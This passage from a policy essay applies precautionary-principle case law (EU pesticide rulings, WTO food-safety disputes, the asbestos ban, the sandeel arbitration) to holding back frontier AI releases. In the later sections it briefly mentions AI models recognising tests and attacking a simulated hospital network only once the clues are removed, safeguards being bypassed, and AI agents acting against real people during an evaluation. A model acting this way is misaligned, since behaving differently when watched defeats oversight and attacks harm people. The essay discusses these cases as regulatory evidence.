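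American chemicals law shows how the second arrangement can fail. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency generally needed some evidence that a chemical was risky, or that people were heavily exposed to it, before it could order the manufacturer to test it. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the agency had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests, and it now requires the agency to make a safety finding on each new chemical before production begins.

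Opponents of requiring proof of safety argue that it can become a ban that no legislator has voted for. In 2001 the seed company Pioneer applied for permission to grow a modified maize in the EU. The European Food Safety Authority repeatedly found it safe, but the Commission did not move the application forward, and in 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. Pioneer bore the cost of the delay. Critics, including Durodié (2024), see this case as typical. *Thirty years of precaution*, his paper for the think tank MCC Brussels, argues that the EU's use of the principle strangles innovation. Officials also have more incentive to avoid a harmful approval than a harmful delay. If they approve a model that helps someone attack a hospital, everyone will know who approved it. If a hospital is attacked while a model that could have found the flaw is still under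 review, few people will connect the attack to the delay.

Both arguments are partly right, and they partly concern different burdens. The developer's better access to evidence is a strong reason to make it produce the tests, whatever else the law provides. It is a weaker reason to rule against the developer whenever the tests leave doubt, because tests of safeguards always leave some. The case for keeping a model off the market while doubt remains depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An official who wrongly clears a hosted model can still act on evidence of misuse, taking on the burden that *Artegodan* places on an authority withdrawing an approval. Open weights cannot be recalled once published, so any burden on the developer has to apply before publication.

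## Whether the restriction is proportionate

A regulator can identify a real danger, study it properly, meet its burden of proof and still lose because the restriction goes too far. Pfizer also argued this when it sued over the antibiotic virginiamycin, but the judges disagreed, partly because farmers could raise pigs without growth promoters if they accepted higher costs. Other companies have had more success with the argument. It suits AI developers well, because officials who fear a model usually have a milder option than banning its release.

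### The tests in Luxembourg and Geneva

In EU law a measure is proportionate if it passes three steps:

- Suitability: the measure can help to achieve its aim.
- Necessity: no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim as well.
- Balance: the disadvantages are not out of proportion to the aim.

Suppose a town bans wood-burning stoves to clean its winter air. If nearly all the smoke comes from a power station, the ban is unsuitable. If a cheap filter would cut the smoke just as much, the ban is unnecessary. If the ban leaves pensioners without heating for a barely measurable improvement in air quality, it is excessive, even if nothing milder would work.

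EU judges apply the proportionality test less strictly than its wording suggests. In farm policy, which includes pesticides, they annul a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim.

Article 5.6 of the WTO's SPS Agreement resembles the necessity step, because it bars health measures that restrict trade more than the government's chosen level of protection requires. Under a footnote, a complaining government must identify another measure that is reasonably available, achieves the same level of protection and restricts trade significantly less. The article has no equivalent of the balance step, so a country that tolerates almost no risk from a plant disease may keep a very costly restriction that prevents very little damage, as long as no milder measure keeps the disease out equally well.

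*Australia* (2010), the WTO appeal report in a dispute over apples, shows how hard it is to prove that a milder restriction would be enough. New Zealand asked for access to the Australian market in January 1999, and Australia finished its risk analysis in November 2006. Australia then attached so many conditions that New Zealand complained. A panel agreed that the rules on fire blight and on a small fly, the apple leafcurling midge, were stricter than Australia needed. New Zealand had proposed importing only mature apples without symptoms and inspecting a sample from each consignment for the midge. Although Australia still lost the case on scientific grounds, the Appellate Body reversed the panel on this point because the panel had not properly established that these alternatives would meet Australia's level of protection.

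Article 5.5 requires governments to avoid arbitrary differences in the level of protection they apply to different situations, if the differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. In 1998 the Appellate Body found that Australia had broken this rule by banning uncooked Canadian salmon for fear of fish diseases while admitting frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which were at least as risky.

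An inconsistency does not always decide the case. In the beef hormones dispute, the Appellate Body found no justification for Europe allowing pig feed to contain two growth-promoting drugs that raised similar cancer fears. It still found no breach of Article 5.5, because it did not think Europe was using the difference to restrict trade.

### Two pesticide cases decided on one day

In 2012, after beekeepers had lost colonies, the European Commission reviewed its approvals for four insecticides, fipronil and the neonicotinoids clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid. Farmers often put neonicotinoids on seed so that the chemical spreads through the growing plant. The European Food Safety Authority had about eight months to reassess the neonicotinoids. In 2013 the Commission barred them from around 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers, except in greenhouses or when sprayed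 after flowering. It confined fipronil to greenhouses and a few vegetables harvested before they flower.

The manufacturers sued, and the General Court of the European Union decided both cases on 17 May 2018. It rejected every claim by Bayer and Syngenta, but BASF, which made fipronil, won most of its case. The court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions introduced at EU* (2018), explains that the Commission had restricted fipronil without first assessing the consequences of acting and of not acting. The court treated this as a breach of the precautionary principle itself. The Commission had promised such an assessment in its Communication of 2000.

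The Commission had done very little more for the neonicotinoids. It could produce an internal note of January 2013 to the responsible commissioner, with an annex that summarised an industry-funded study of the economic effects of a ban and reported that environmental groups wanted a total ban. The judges in *Bayer CropScience* held that this was enough. Officials must find out the likely effects and take them into account, but they do not have to write a formal report or calculate the costs exactly, because precaution is needed only when they cannot foresee every consequence.

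A few pages of briefing made the difference between a lawful restriction and an unlawful one. The duty to prepare them takes little work to meet, and it makes officials find out who a ban will burden before they impose it.

Bayer and Syngenta also argued that the restrictions might harm bees, because farmers who lost neonicotinoids would go back to older products that they had to spray in larger doses. The judges agreed that the Commission should have expected some of this. But the companies' study covered economics and the carbon balance, not the effect of the replacement sprays on bees. The judges also noted that national governments could allow a forbidden use for up to 120 days if farmers had no alternative.

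The judges' next reason was weaker. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses for years without reporting any ill effects, and the judges let the Commission infer that there were no significant ones. Syngenta replied that "if one does not look one will not find". That objection is fair, because the lack of reports from four ministries is poor evidence about effects on insects.

Syngenta also argued that the Commission had been inconsistent, because it had approved another insecticide, chlorantraniliprole, without applying the newer scientific thinking on bees. The judges answered that the maker of chlorantraniliprole had applied for approval under older rules, and that one example did not prove a practice.

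*Afton Chemical* (2010) shows that the EU's legislators have more discretion than the Commission. The EU had capped the amount of a manganese additive, MMT, in petrol at 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. The manufacturer objected that the Commission's impact assessment had never considered such a cap. The Court of Justice upheld the cap, ruling that an impact assessment does not bind the Council and the Parliament, which may choose a stricter measure than the ones it examined. It helped that the legislators had set a limit instead of a ban, and had told the Commission to develop a test that could lead them to revise the limit. If they wrote a release limit into the AI Act itself, a developer would find it harder to challenge than a Commission decision against one model.

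### The asbestos ban

American judges once demanded far more justification for a restriction. The Environmental Protection Agency began work on an asbestos rule in 1979, reviewed over a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives saved were discounted, and would cost $450 million to $800 million. Averaged over the whole rule, the cost was roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

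In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, set aside most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges looked at the products one by one. On the agency's own numbers, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. Banning shingles would save about a third of one life, at $72 million to $106 million per life. The cost per life saved was $14 million to $54 million for coatings and $7 million to $8 million for paper products. Averaging the costs across products had made the expensive bans look cheaper than they were.

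Some of the figures were unfair to the agency because it had counted only the lives saved over 13 years, although asbestos can take decades to kill. A longer count might have made the ban look better. The agency instead cited the uncounted later lives to justify the cost, and the judges refused to let an unknown number settle the matter.

The agency's larger problem was its statute. The Toxic Substances Control Act required it to use the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection, and listed the possible restrictions in order of severity, from warning labels up to a total ban. The judges held that an agency could not pass over milder options without working out their costs and benefits and showing that none would be adequate. The agency had compared only a world without new regulation and a world without asbestos, which the court dismissed as a "comparison of two static worlds".

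The judges also faulted the agency for refusing to consider the dangers of the products that would replace asbestos, writing that "a death is a death" whichever product causes it. Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives the ban was supposed to save. Engineers the agency had commissioned warned that asbestos-free replacement brakes might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones, but the agency left that problem to the highway safety regulator. The likely substitutes for asbestos water pipes also carried cancer risks.

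Bayer and Syngenta lost this argument about substitutes, but the two courts were closer in their reasoning than in their results. The Fifth Circuit required the agency to address the dangers of a substitute only once somebody had produced credible evidence of them, and did not expect it to find and test every possible substitute. The asbestos companies had such evidence, some of it from the agency's own files, and the pesticide companies did not.

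The ban survived only for new uses of asbestos and a few products that companies had already stopped making. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency never again tried to use the Act to ban a chemical already on the market, and officials, campaigners and members of Congress argued for decades about why the rule had failed.

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The agency now decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost. If the chemical does, the agency must restrict it until the risk is no longer unreasonable. Officials still consider costs and substitutes when choosing among restrictions, but they no longer have to rule out every milder one. In March 2024 the agency used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that Americans were still importing.

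A statute on frontier models should require officials to compare a few realistic options, but it should not use the phrase "least burdensome," which Congress removed from the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The risks of substitutes matter here too, since a hospital that cannot use a blocked model may check its software with a worse one.

### Fishing for sandeels

Sandeels are small fish that seabirds such as puffins and kittiwakes feed to their chicks, and that Danish factories turn into fishmeal and oil. In March 2024, the UK and Scottish governments closed their North Sea waters to sandeel fishing. EU boats, mostly Danish, held almost all the quotas there, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (2025). The EU, which usually defends precaution, took the UK to arbitration under their post-Brexit trade agreement.

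The agreement requires each side to base fishing measures on the best available scientific advice. British agencies had used a computer model of the North Sea food web to estimate that a full closure could increase the total weight of seabirds by about 7% in ten years. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), the three arbitrators said the model had probably overstated the benefit because of how it calculated deaths from fishing, but they accepted that both closures still rested on the best available science.

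Proportionality was a separate claim, and the treaty required only that a government "have regard to" the principle of applying proportionate measures. The arbitrators read this as requiring officials to identify the relevant costs and benefits and weigh them. The benefits need not exceed the costs, because puffins and fishing revenue can't be measured in a common unit, but a measure becomes more doubtful the further its costs exceed its benefits. The arbitrators would check whether officials had left out something important enough to distort the weighing, but would not redo it themselves.

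Before the English closure, officials considered EU boats' lost revenue, which they put at £41.2 million a year, and the effect on Danish factories. But the trade agreement gave EU boats full access to British waters until 30 June 2026, to provide a period of stability after Brexit. The papers that went to ministers did not discuss this period and merely asserted, in one sentence, that the closure broke no access obligations. The arbitrators held that losing a negotiated right is a different harm from losing the money that the right would have earned. Officials also had not explained why protecting the birds could not wait until the period ended. The English closure therefore failed the proportionality test.

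The arbitrators upheld the Scottish closure. After the ruling, the UK government said it had no duty to reopen English waters and would work in good faith to comply.

The EU did not win on every point. It proposed closing only the areas where seabirds feed while raising chicks, but it defined those areas too loosely for the arbitrators to judge whether this would work. Officials had earlier rejected partial closures because they expected boats to fish harder in the areas left open. Like New Zealand's, the EU's alternative was plausible but not detailed enough to succeed.

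Officials could make a comparable mistake with AI. Suppose they promise a developer a decision within 30 days, and hospitals sign contracts relying on that promise. If the officials then block the model for a year, their reasons should address the broken promise as well as the lost sales.

### Restrictions on release, from mild to severe

Officials who want to limit a frontier model can choose among at least six restrictions. The table lists them roughly in order of severity for a developer that offers its model as a hosted service.

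| Restriction | What it costs | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | Engineering time, and some harmless requests refused | Attackers who find a way round them |
| Monitoring of use | Staff, and some of the users' privacy | Harm done before anyone notices |
| Trusted access for a period | Most customers, temporarily | Misuse by a vetted user or through a stolen account |
| Delay for everyone | All customers, temporarily, including those who would use the model for defence | Any fault that nobody finds in the meantime |
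| Refusal of general release | The public market, indefinitely | Misuse by whoever still has access |
| Refusal of open weights | All independent copies and modified versions | Misuse through the hosted service |

The restriction in the last row is the hardest to classify. It doesn't burden a company that sells access to a hosted model and never meant to publish the weights, but it is as bad as a ban for a company whose whole business depends on publishing them.

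A stricter restriction does not necessarily protect the public better. Trusted access is milder than a delay but may be more effective, because vetted security firms can use the model to repair software while criminals cannot use it to attack. If nobody uses a delay for testing or repairs, it only postpones the danger.

A regulator applying the necessity step would start at the top of the table and stop at the first option, or combination of options, that achieves its chosen level of protection. It should record why the milder options fall short for this model. AISI got round every system's safeguards, which is a good reason not to rely on safeguards alone when the possible harm is very large. Monitoring and trusted access do not depend on the model refusing requests, so AISI's result is a poor reason to skip them. The question of necessity also arises for the export controls that the Commerce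 Department imposed on two Anthropic models in June.

For downloadable weights, the first two options are mostly unavailable, because users can strip out the refusals and the developer cannot see how they use the model. The mildest suitable measure may then be severe, which would not show that the regulator had been careless.

### Marginal risk

A developer facing a restriction will usually reply that people can already do the same harm with other tools. This argument about marginal risk bears on suitability, because blocking a model achieves little if attackers will use a rival's instead. It also raises the same concern as the consistency rule in Article 5.5. A regulator that blocks one company's model but leaves an equally capable one on sale is acting much as Australia did when it banned salmon imports but allowed imports of bait fish.

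The comparison has to be close. In *Bayer CropScience*, the judges asked whether the two insecticides had gone through the same procedure under the same rules. Two AI models with the same score on a hacking test may also pose different risks if one has better safeguards or its developer closes abusive accounts faster. The regulator should compare what an attacker can actually get out of each product.

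Even if a government's rules are proven inconsistent, it does not have to permit both products. Australia could have corrected its breach by tightening its rules on herring and ornamental fish. Similarly, a regulator can restrict both a new model and its rival if both are hosted. But it cannot restrict a rival whose weights people around the world have already downloaded, so in that case the new model's marginal risk is lower.

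Safety advocates object that comparing each new model only with the one before it allows small increases in risk to add up. Suppose each release lets an unskilled attacker break into another 2% of hospital networks. Each increase seems too small to justify a ban, but after ten releases the attacker can break into 20% of the networks, and no official has decided that this was acceptable.

The objection holds for comparisons with the latest model, but a regulator can choose another baseline. Trade law compares a measure with a level of protection that the government has set in advance. A regulator could likewise set a limit on the added danger it will tolerate from all releases in a year, and count each new model against it. The danger would be hard to measure, and developers would race to release models before the allowance ran out, but someone would still have to decide how much total danger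 to accept.

Marginal risk also changes with time. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. If that is right, a restriction would have prevented little after the first seven months.

### A worked example

Take a model that is good at finding flaws in software. All the figures here are invented:

- General release brings the public $50 million of benefits a month for 12 months, until better models replace it.
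- During a 30-day trusted-access period, vetted users obtain $20 million of that month's $50 million.
- There is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden fault that criminals would exploit after a general release.
- If the fault exists, vetted users find it in 80% of cases, and the developer repairs it before the general release.
- If criminals exploit the fault in a hosted model, they do $500 million of damage before the developer stops them.

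Immediate release brings $600 million of benefits and a 10% chance of $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, which leaves a net benefit of $550 million. The trusted-access period reduces the benefits by $30 million, but the fault then reaches the public only if it exists and the vetted users miss it, which has a 2% chance of happening. The expected damage falls to $10 million, which leaves $560 million. Refusing the release altogether brings nothing.

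Trusted access comes out only $10 million ahead of immediate release. If the chance of a fault were 5%, immediate release would be ahead by the same amount, $575 million to $565 million. A court should leave a choice that close to the regulator. Refusal is not a close choice, because it gives up $570 million of benefits to avoid the last $10 million of expected damage.

Now suppose the developer plans to publish the weights. It could not then cut off anyone's access or fix the copies on other people's computers, so we assume an exploited fault would cause $40 billion in damage. Everything else stays the same.

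| Option (invented figures, $ million) | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 550 | −3,400 |
| 30 days of trusted access, then general release | 560 | −230 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The 30-day period is no longer enough. A 2% chance of losing $40 billion is an expected loss of $800 million, which is more than the model is worth. Refusing to allow release of the weights is now the better option, and the developer could still offer the model as a hosted service and bring in the $560 million.

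A longer trial could change the answer again. Suppose vetted users had 90 days and found the fault in 95% of cases. Publishing the weights would then be worth $310 million, more than keeping the model off the market but less than offering it as a hosted service. Publication would be the best choice only if people gained at least $250 million more from having the weights than from using the service.

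Marginal risk also matters here. If a similar model is already available for download and criminals would use it to do 90% of the damage anyway, the new weights add only $4 billion of harm. Publishing them after the 30-day trial is then worth $490 million, and a modest extra benefit from open weights would justify it.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a paper in decision theory, sets out the same structure more formally. It reconciles mild versions of the precautionary principle and a rival principle that favours innovation, then uses the result to justify regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of limited scope) and identify their limits. No court expects a regulator to do this kind of calculation, and after *Bayer CropScience* an EU official may need only a few honest pages on the consequences. But the paper shows which facts those pages should cover: how likely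 testers are to find a fault, how quickly the developer can stop the damage, and how much of the damage would happen even without the release.

### Open weights

Some developers and researchers think precaution is biased against them. The guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that companies with closed models can comply with licences, export controls and uncertain liability rules because they control who uses their products. Developers who publish weights have no such control, so a rule that looks neutral burdens them more. The commentary warns that everybody will probably end up renting capable AI from a few large firms.

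The commentary's test for restrictions is close to the necessity step. It argues that open models should be legal by default, and that officials should restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures cannot reduce it. It looks for those measures outside the model. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair flaws, and firms that sell DNA or fertiliser can check their customers. It also lists what people lose when the weights stay private. Outsiders cannot inspect the model for hidden faults or adapt it to a specialised job, and a hospital cannot run it without sending data to the developer. A regulator who refused open weights without considering these losses would be in the Commission's position in the fipronil case.

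The commentary said in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that is no longer true for exploiting software flaws.

The main reply is that releasing a model's weights can be irreversible. The commentary concedes that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if its dangerous abilities come to light only after release. An official can reverse a mistaken decision to withhold the weights, but not a mistaken decision to release them. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration singles out irreversible damage for the same reason. A rule is also not discriminatory merely because it burdens one group more than another. The sandeel closures fell almost entirely on EU boats, but the arbitrators found no discrimination. They asked whether there was a clear link between the difference in treatment and a legitimate aim. For open models, the link is that nobody can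 recall downloaded weights.

Taken too far, the argument that released weights cannot be recalled would justify banning any publication, since scientific papers cannot be recalled either and most are harmless. Irreversibility matters much only when the possible damage is severe, so it cannot justify withholding the weights of a model that merely might have some unknown fault. Withholding weights can also do permanent damage, if an open-weight company runs out of money while it waits or its customers build their systems around a rival's service.

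Companies already use a middle course. OpenAI approved the open release of its GPT-OSS model in 2025 partly because the model was weaker than its closed ones, including GPT-5, which it launched two days later. A regulator could similarly require that the most capable models be available only as hosted services until defenders have had time to use them or comparable weights are available elsewhere. A rule that kept weights private permanently, even after anyone could download a better model, would fail at the suitability step because it would no longer prevent anything.

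## Provisional measures and the duty to review them

A restriction that would be excessive as a permanent ban can be reasonable if it lasts a month. Officials who do not yet know how dangerous a product is may suspend it temporarily, which lawyers call a provisional measure. Most legal systems allow this on condition that officials use the time to gather evidence and then review the restriction.

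International lawyers also use "provisional measures" for the interim orders that a court makes during a lawsuit. A regulator adopts a provisional measure because it knows too little about a product, whereas a court makes an interim order to prevent irreparable damage before it decides who is right. The same AI model could be subject to both. For example, the Commerce Department might hold back a release for 30 days, and the developer might ask a judge to lift the hold until trial, as Pfizer did without success over the antibiotic virginiamycin in 1999.

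### Moths and the four conditions

The WTO's SPS Agreement normally forbids a health measure without sufficient scientific evidence. But if the relevant evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a government to adopt a measure provisionally, based on the information it has, including from international organisations and other governments' rules.

The leading interpretation comes from a dispute over Japan's ban on eight kinds of fruit and nuts from the United States, including apples, cherries and walnuts, because they could carry the codling moth. Japan would lift the ban if exporters proved that a treatment was as effective as the ban, which in practice meant fumigating the crop with methyl bromide, sometimes with cold storage as well. But it required a new test for each variety, so approval for one variety of cherry did not cover another.

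The WTO's *Japan* (1999), the Appellate Body's report on the dispute, set out four conditions for a provisional measure:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases the measure on the pertinent information available.
- The government looks for the additional information it needs to assess the risk more objectively.
- The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

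A measure must meet all of these conditions to qualify for the exemption. Japan had argued that meeting the first two was enough, which would have let a government adopt a measure because evidence was lacking and then do nothing further.

Japan lost on the last two conditions. It said that it was learning about new varieties by importing them, and that the treaty obliged it only to "seek" information. The Appellate Body agreed that a government need not obtain any particular result or follow any set procedure. But the information has to bear on the risk, and nothing Japan had collected addressed whether differences between varieties change how well the treatment works. Dr Ducom, one of the panel's experts, said that such differences had shown up several times in tests, but that the treatment was effective each time in the confirmatory test. He regretted that nobody had run a research programme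 on the subject.

What counts as a reasonable time depends on how hard it is to get the missing information and on the kind of measure. The panel had found that Japan could have gathered the information fairly easily. Japan's duty to review began only in January 1995, when the treaty took effect, but almost four years was still too long.

### Fire blight

Japan appeared before the Appellate Body again in 2003 to defend its rules against fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Wind, rain, insects and birds carry ooze from infected fruit to open flowers. Growers first reported the disease in New York State in 1793, and it had reached New Zealand by 1919, Britain by 1957 and Egypt by 1964. Japan said it had never had fire blight, and the United States accepted this for the purposes of the case.

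Japan accepted American apples only from certified orchards in Washington and Oregon. An orchard had to be free of the disease and of other plants that could host it, with a 500-metre buffer zone around it. One diseased tree in the orchard or the zone disqualified the whole orchard. Inspectors had to visit at least three times a year (at blossom, when the fruit was small, and at harvest) and again after a severe storm. Growers then had to dip the apples in a chlorine solution, disinfect the crates and the packing house, and keep fruit for Japan separate.

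The panel found that apple fruit was unlikely to bring fire blight into Japan, and called Japan's rules "clearly disproportionate" to the risk. Japan replied that its rules were at least valid as a provisional measure. It distinguished "new uncertainty", about a risk that scientists have only just noticed, from "unresolved uncertainty", which remains after long study. It said fire blight was a case of unresolved uncertainty because nobody had managed to trace how the bacteria crossed oceans.

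In *Japan – Apples* (2003), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the argument that scientific uncertainty is enough to trigger Article 5.7. The article applies when evidence is insufficient, meaning that it does not allow an adequate risk assessment "in quantitative or qualitative terms". The panel had found a large body of good research on whether apples spread fire blight, and experts were increasingly confident in its conclusion that the risk was negligible. Japan could therefore assess the risk despite some open questions. It relaxed its rules in 2005, after a second panel found that its first revision was still too strict.

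This ruling excludes what many people think of as the typical case for precaution, in which scientists have studied something for decades and still disagree. The beef hormones ruling allows a government in that position to assess the risk, side with a qualified minority of scientists and adopt an ordinary measure. But the government cannot use the disagreement as a reason to put off finishing the assessment.

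### Evidence that becomes insufficient again

After Europe lost the hormones case in 1998, it commissioned 17 new studies. In 2003 it banned one hormone, oestradiol, permanently and the other five provisionally, while it looked for more complete information. It said it now complied with the treaty. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their retaliatory tariffs, so Europe brought its own complaint.

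The panel in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) thought that Europe could not call the evidence on the five hormones insufficient, because international experts had already assessed them and set standards. Only a "critical mass" of new research that put the fundamentals of existing knowledge in question could change that. The Appellate Body found this test too rigid and reversed the panel. Evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient without scientists overturning everything they believed. New evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether the older research still allows an objective assessment, rather than merely adding detail.

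The Appellate Body did not decide whether Europe's studies met the test. It found other faults in the panel's work, could not complete the analysis, and told the two sides to start new proceedings. The United States and Europe instead agreed in 2009 that Europe would import more hormone-free beef and the United States would reduce its tariffs.

### The moratorium on modified crops

A government can also restrict a product by never deciding whether to approve it. Between October 1998 and May 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified crop or food. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing, and applications stalled, although no law ordered a halt. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003.

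The panel in *EC – Biotech* (2006) found that a general moratorium had existed in practice, although the EU denied it. Under the SPS Agreement, governments must complete approval procedures without undue delay, and the panel held that the moratorium had broken this rule. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. The EU argued that the science was still developing and that its new laws were not ready. The panel accepted that gaps in the evidence may justify a cautious decision, such as a provisional ban or an approval with conditions, but not a failure to reach a decision.

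The panel also examined nine bans that six EU countries had imposed on crops after the EU had approved them. One was the Italian suspension of modified maize flour that the EU's Court of Justice had considered in 2003. The governments defended the bans as provisional. But the EU's scientific committees had already assessed each product and, after reviewing the governments' objections, had seen no reason to change their conclusions. The panel ruled against all nine bans because those assessments showed that there was enough evidence to assess the risks. The EU did not appeal.

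The panel reviewed the European moratorium even though no formal document imposed it, and such restrictions are otherwise hard to challenge. If officials asked every developer to hold back its models, as they asked OpenAI to do with GPT-5.6, the requests would together look much like that moratorium. A trade tribunal could treat them as a single restriction, but only for products its treaties cover.

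### Article 7 of the EU's food law

EU food law gives governments more leeway. Article 7 of the General Food Law of 2002 allows provisional measures where officials have assessed the available information and identified a possible harm to health, "but scientific uncertainty persists". Japan could have used that wording to argue for its fire blight rules, since the wording covers long-studied questions as well as new ones. The measure must still be proportionate, and officials must review it within a reasonable time, which depends on the kind of risk and research needed. Article 7 sets no end date for these measures.

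Officials have to do the preliminary assessment for everything they restrict. In *Queisser Pharma* (2017), the Court of Justice considered a German ban on food supplements containing amino acids, from which manufacturers could seek exemptions. The Court held that Germany could not ban the whole group if it had studied the risks of only some amino acids. It also objected to a rule that limited every exemption to a fixed period, even for a substance that had proved safe. If AI licences expired automatically, a court that followed this reasoning would ask why a developer must apply again when nothing about the model or the threat has changed.

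### Interim orders from the bench

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets judges make interim orders to protect the rights of the parties or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The southern bluefin tuna dispute began with a disagreement about research. In 1994 Australia, New Zealand and Japan agreed to share a total catch of 11,750 tonnes a year, but later could not agree on whether to change it. Japan began an experimental fishing programme in 1998, saying it needed the data to find out whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand saw the experiment as extra fishing.

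In August 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence on southern bluefin tuna. But Australia, New Zealand and Japan all accepted that the stock was at its lowest level ever, so the judges told them to act with "prudence and caution". Japan could continue its experimental fishing only if the other two agreed or if it counted the catch against its normal quota. The order did not contain the words "precautionary principle". A year later, the arbitrators hearing the full case decided they had no jurisdiction and revoked the order.

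Ireland had less success in 2001, when it tried to stop Britain from opening a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make nuclear reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland feared radioactive discharges and accidents at sea. In the *MOX Plant* case the same tribunal refused to suspend the plant's authorisation. It had to consider only the short period before an arbitration panel could sit, and Britain had given assurances that the plant would cause no extra shipments by sea in that time. The judges ordered the two countries to consult, exchange information about the risks and work out ways to prevent pollution. They again used the phrase "prudence and caution", this time as a reason to cooperate.

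In both cases, the judges were mainly concerned with what could go wrong before a final ruling. Tuna boats would take more fish from a depleted stock every season, whereas the plant would do little in its first few months that a later ruling could not stop.

For AI models, under the same approach, a regulator has the best case for an interim order when it learns that a developer will publish a model's weights next week. Once people have downloaded the weights, a judgment for the regulator is useless. A dispute over a hosted model is closer to *MOX Plant*, since the developer can withdraw the service later. A judge could leave the service running and order the developer to share its test results and report misuse in the meantime.

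*Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to go to court to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely, a technology consultant, praises the idea of a court-enforceable test, but points out that how the bill works will depend on the meaning of "imminent" and the burden of proof, and that Anthropic has not published the full text. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary acts first, and except for constitutional claims no court may review the first order until the Secretary has issued a final one.

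### Insufficient evidence about a new model

When a developer finishes training a model, nobody outside the company has tested it, so the evidence is insufficient under any of these rules and a short hold for testing is easy to defend. Once the developer has published a system card and an outside body such as AISI has run its own tests, an assessment is possible. Experts may still disagree about how dangerous the model is, but under the fire blight ruling that disagreement would not justify a provisional hold. The regulator would have to assess the risk and reach a decision.

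The regulator's one good answer is that plentiful evidence may still be unreliable. The fire blight panel spoke of situations with little or no reliable evidence, and the Appellate Body stressed the word "reliable". If a model can tell that it is being tested, even many reassuring results may not allow an adequate assessment.

Regulators could use this answer to justify too much. Because models in general have become better at recognising tests, a regulator could call the evidence on every new model insufficient and hold all of them indefinitely. A court should ask for signs that the problem affects the model in question and the particular tests the regulator distrusts. Suppose a model refuses to attack a simulated hospital network but attacks it when evaluators remove clues that the network is simulated. The earlier tests are then weak evidence of what the model will do outside the laboratory,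 and the regulator can state exactly what it needs to find out.

*Continued Suspension* helps to determine when a regulator may restrict a model that is already on sale. If a regulator accepted a hosted model because its safeguards withstood months of attack, and a respected laboratory then published a general method for bypassing them, the earlier assessment would no longer describe the danger, even though the model itself had not changed. This would justify a temporary restriction while the developer repaired the safeguards. A restriction would not be justified because another laboratory found that the model scored slightly higher on a known hacking test.

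### Research owed during a hold

Japan's mistake over the codling moth is easy to repeat with AI. A regulator could hold a model, wait for other companies' models to be used, and call this gathering experience. But that would be research into AI in general, when the missing information is about the held model. When the regulator imposes the hold, it should write down what it does not know, and then run tests that could provide that information. If it fears that criminals could use the model against hospitals, it needs to know how often the model succeeds in a realistic copy of a hospital's network, how much skill its user needs, and whether outsiders can get the same help with the safeguards on.

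The regulator also cannot keep a provisional measure in place while it waits for better laws. Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops lasted so long partly because governments wanted labelling rules first. A US agency that held back a model until Congress passed an AI bill would be doing the same thing.

Research can itself do damage. Australia and New Zealand made this complaint about Japan's research fishing for tuna, and AISI had to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations in August after AI agents acted against real people during a test. The tribunal let the tuna research continue within the existing catch limit. A regulator could similarly let a few hospitals and security firms use the model during the hold, treat their use as part of the study, and cap the number of accounts. That would give the regulator evidence from real use, which laboratory tests cannot supply, without a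 general release.

The developer also has a duty to give testers access to the model, including a version with its safeguards off, because they cannot answer the regulator's questions without it. Japan could have collected the information itself in the moth case, but an AI regulator usually cannot. A fair rule would therefore pause the review deadline while a developer withholds what the testers need.

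### A reasonable time

The Appellate Body's two factors support short holds for AI. Evaluators can obtain much of the missing information in days or weeks, because testing software does not require waiting for a crop to grow or a cancer to develop. A hold also becomes more burdensome with each month. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by the beginning of December AISI had reported on tests of Mythos 5.2. A regulator that took almost four years, as Japan did with fruit, would be reviewing an obsolete model.

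The time limits now in use or under discussion differ by more than their lengths:

| Measure | Length | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, voluntary | The developer can release the model to trusted partners |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | At least 21 days | The developer can release the model |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), provisional order | 45 days at most | The order lapses unless a final order replaces it |
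| FRONTIER Act (July text), final order | 90 days | The order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding |
| SAFE AI Act | None announced | Not specified |
| OpenAI's own pause | 11 days | The company resumed work |

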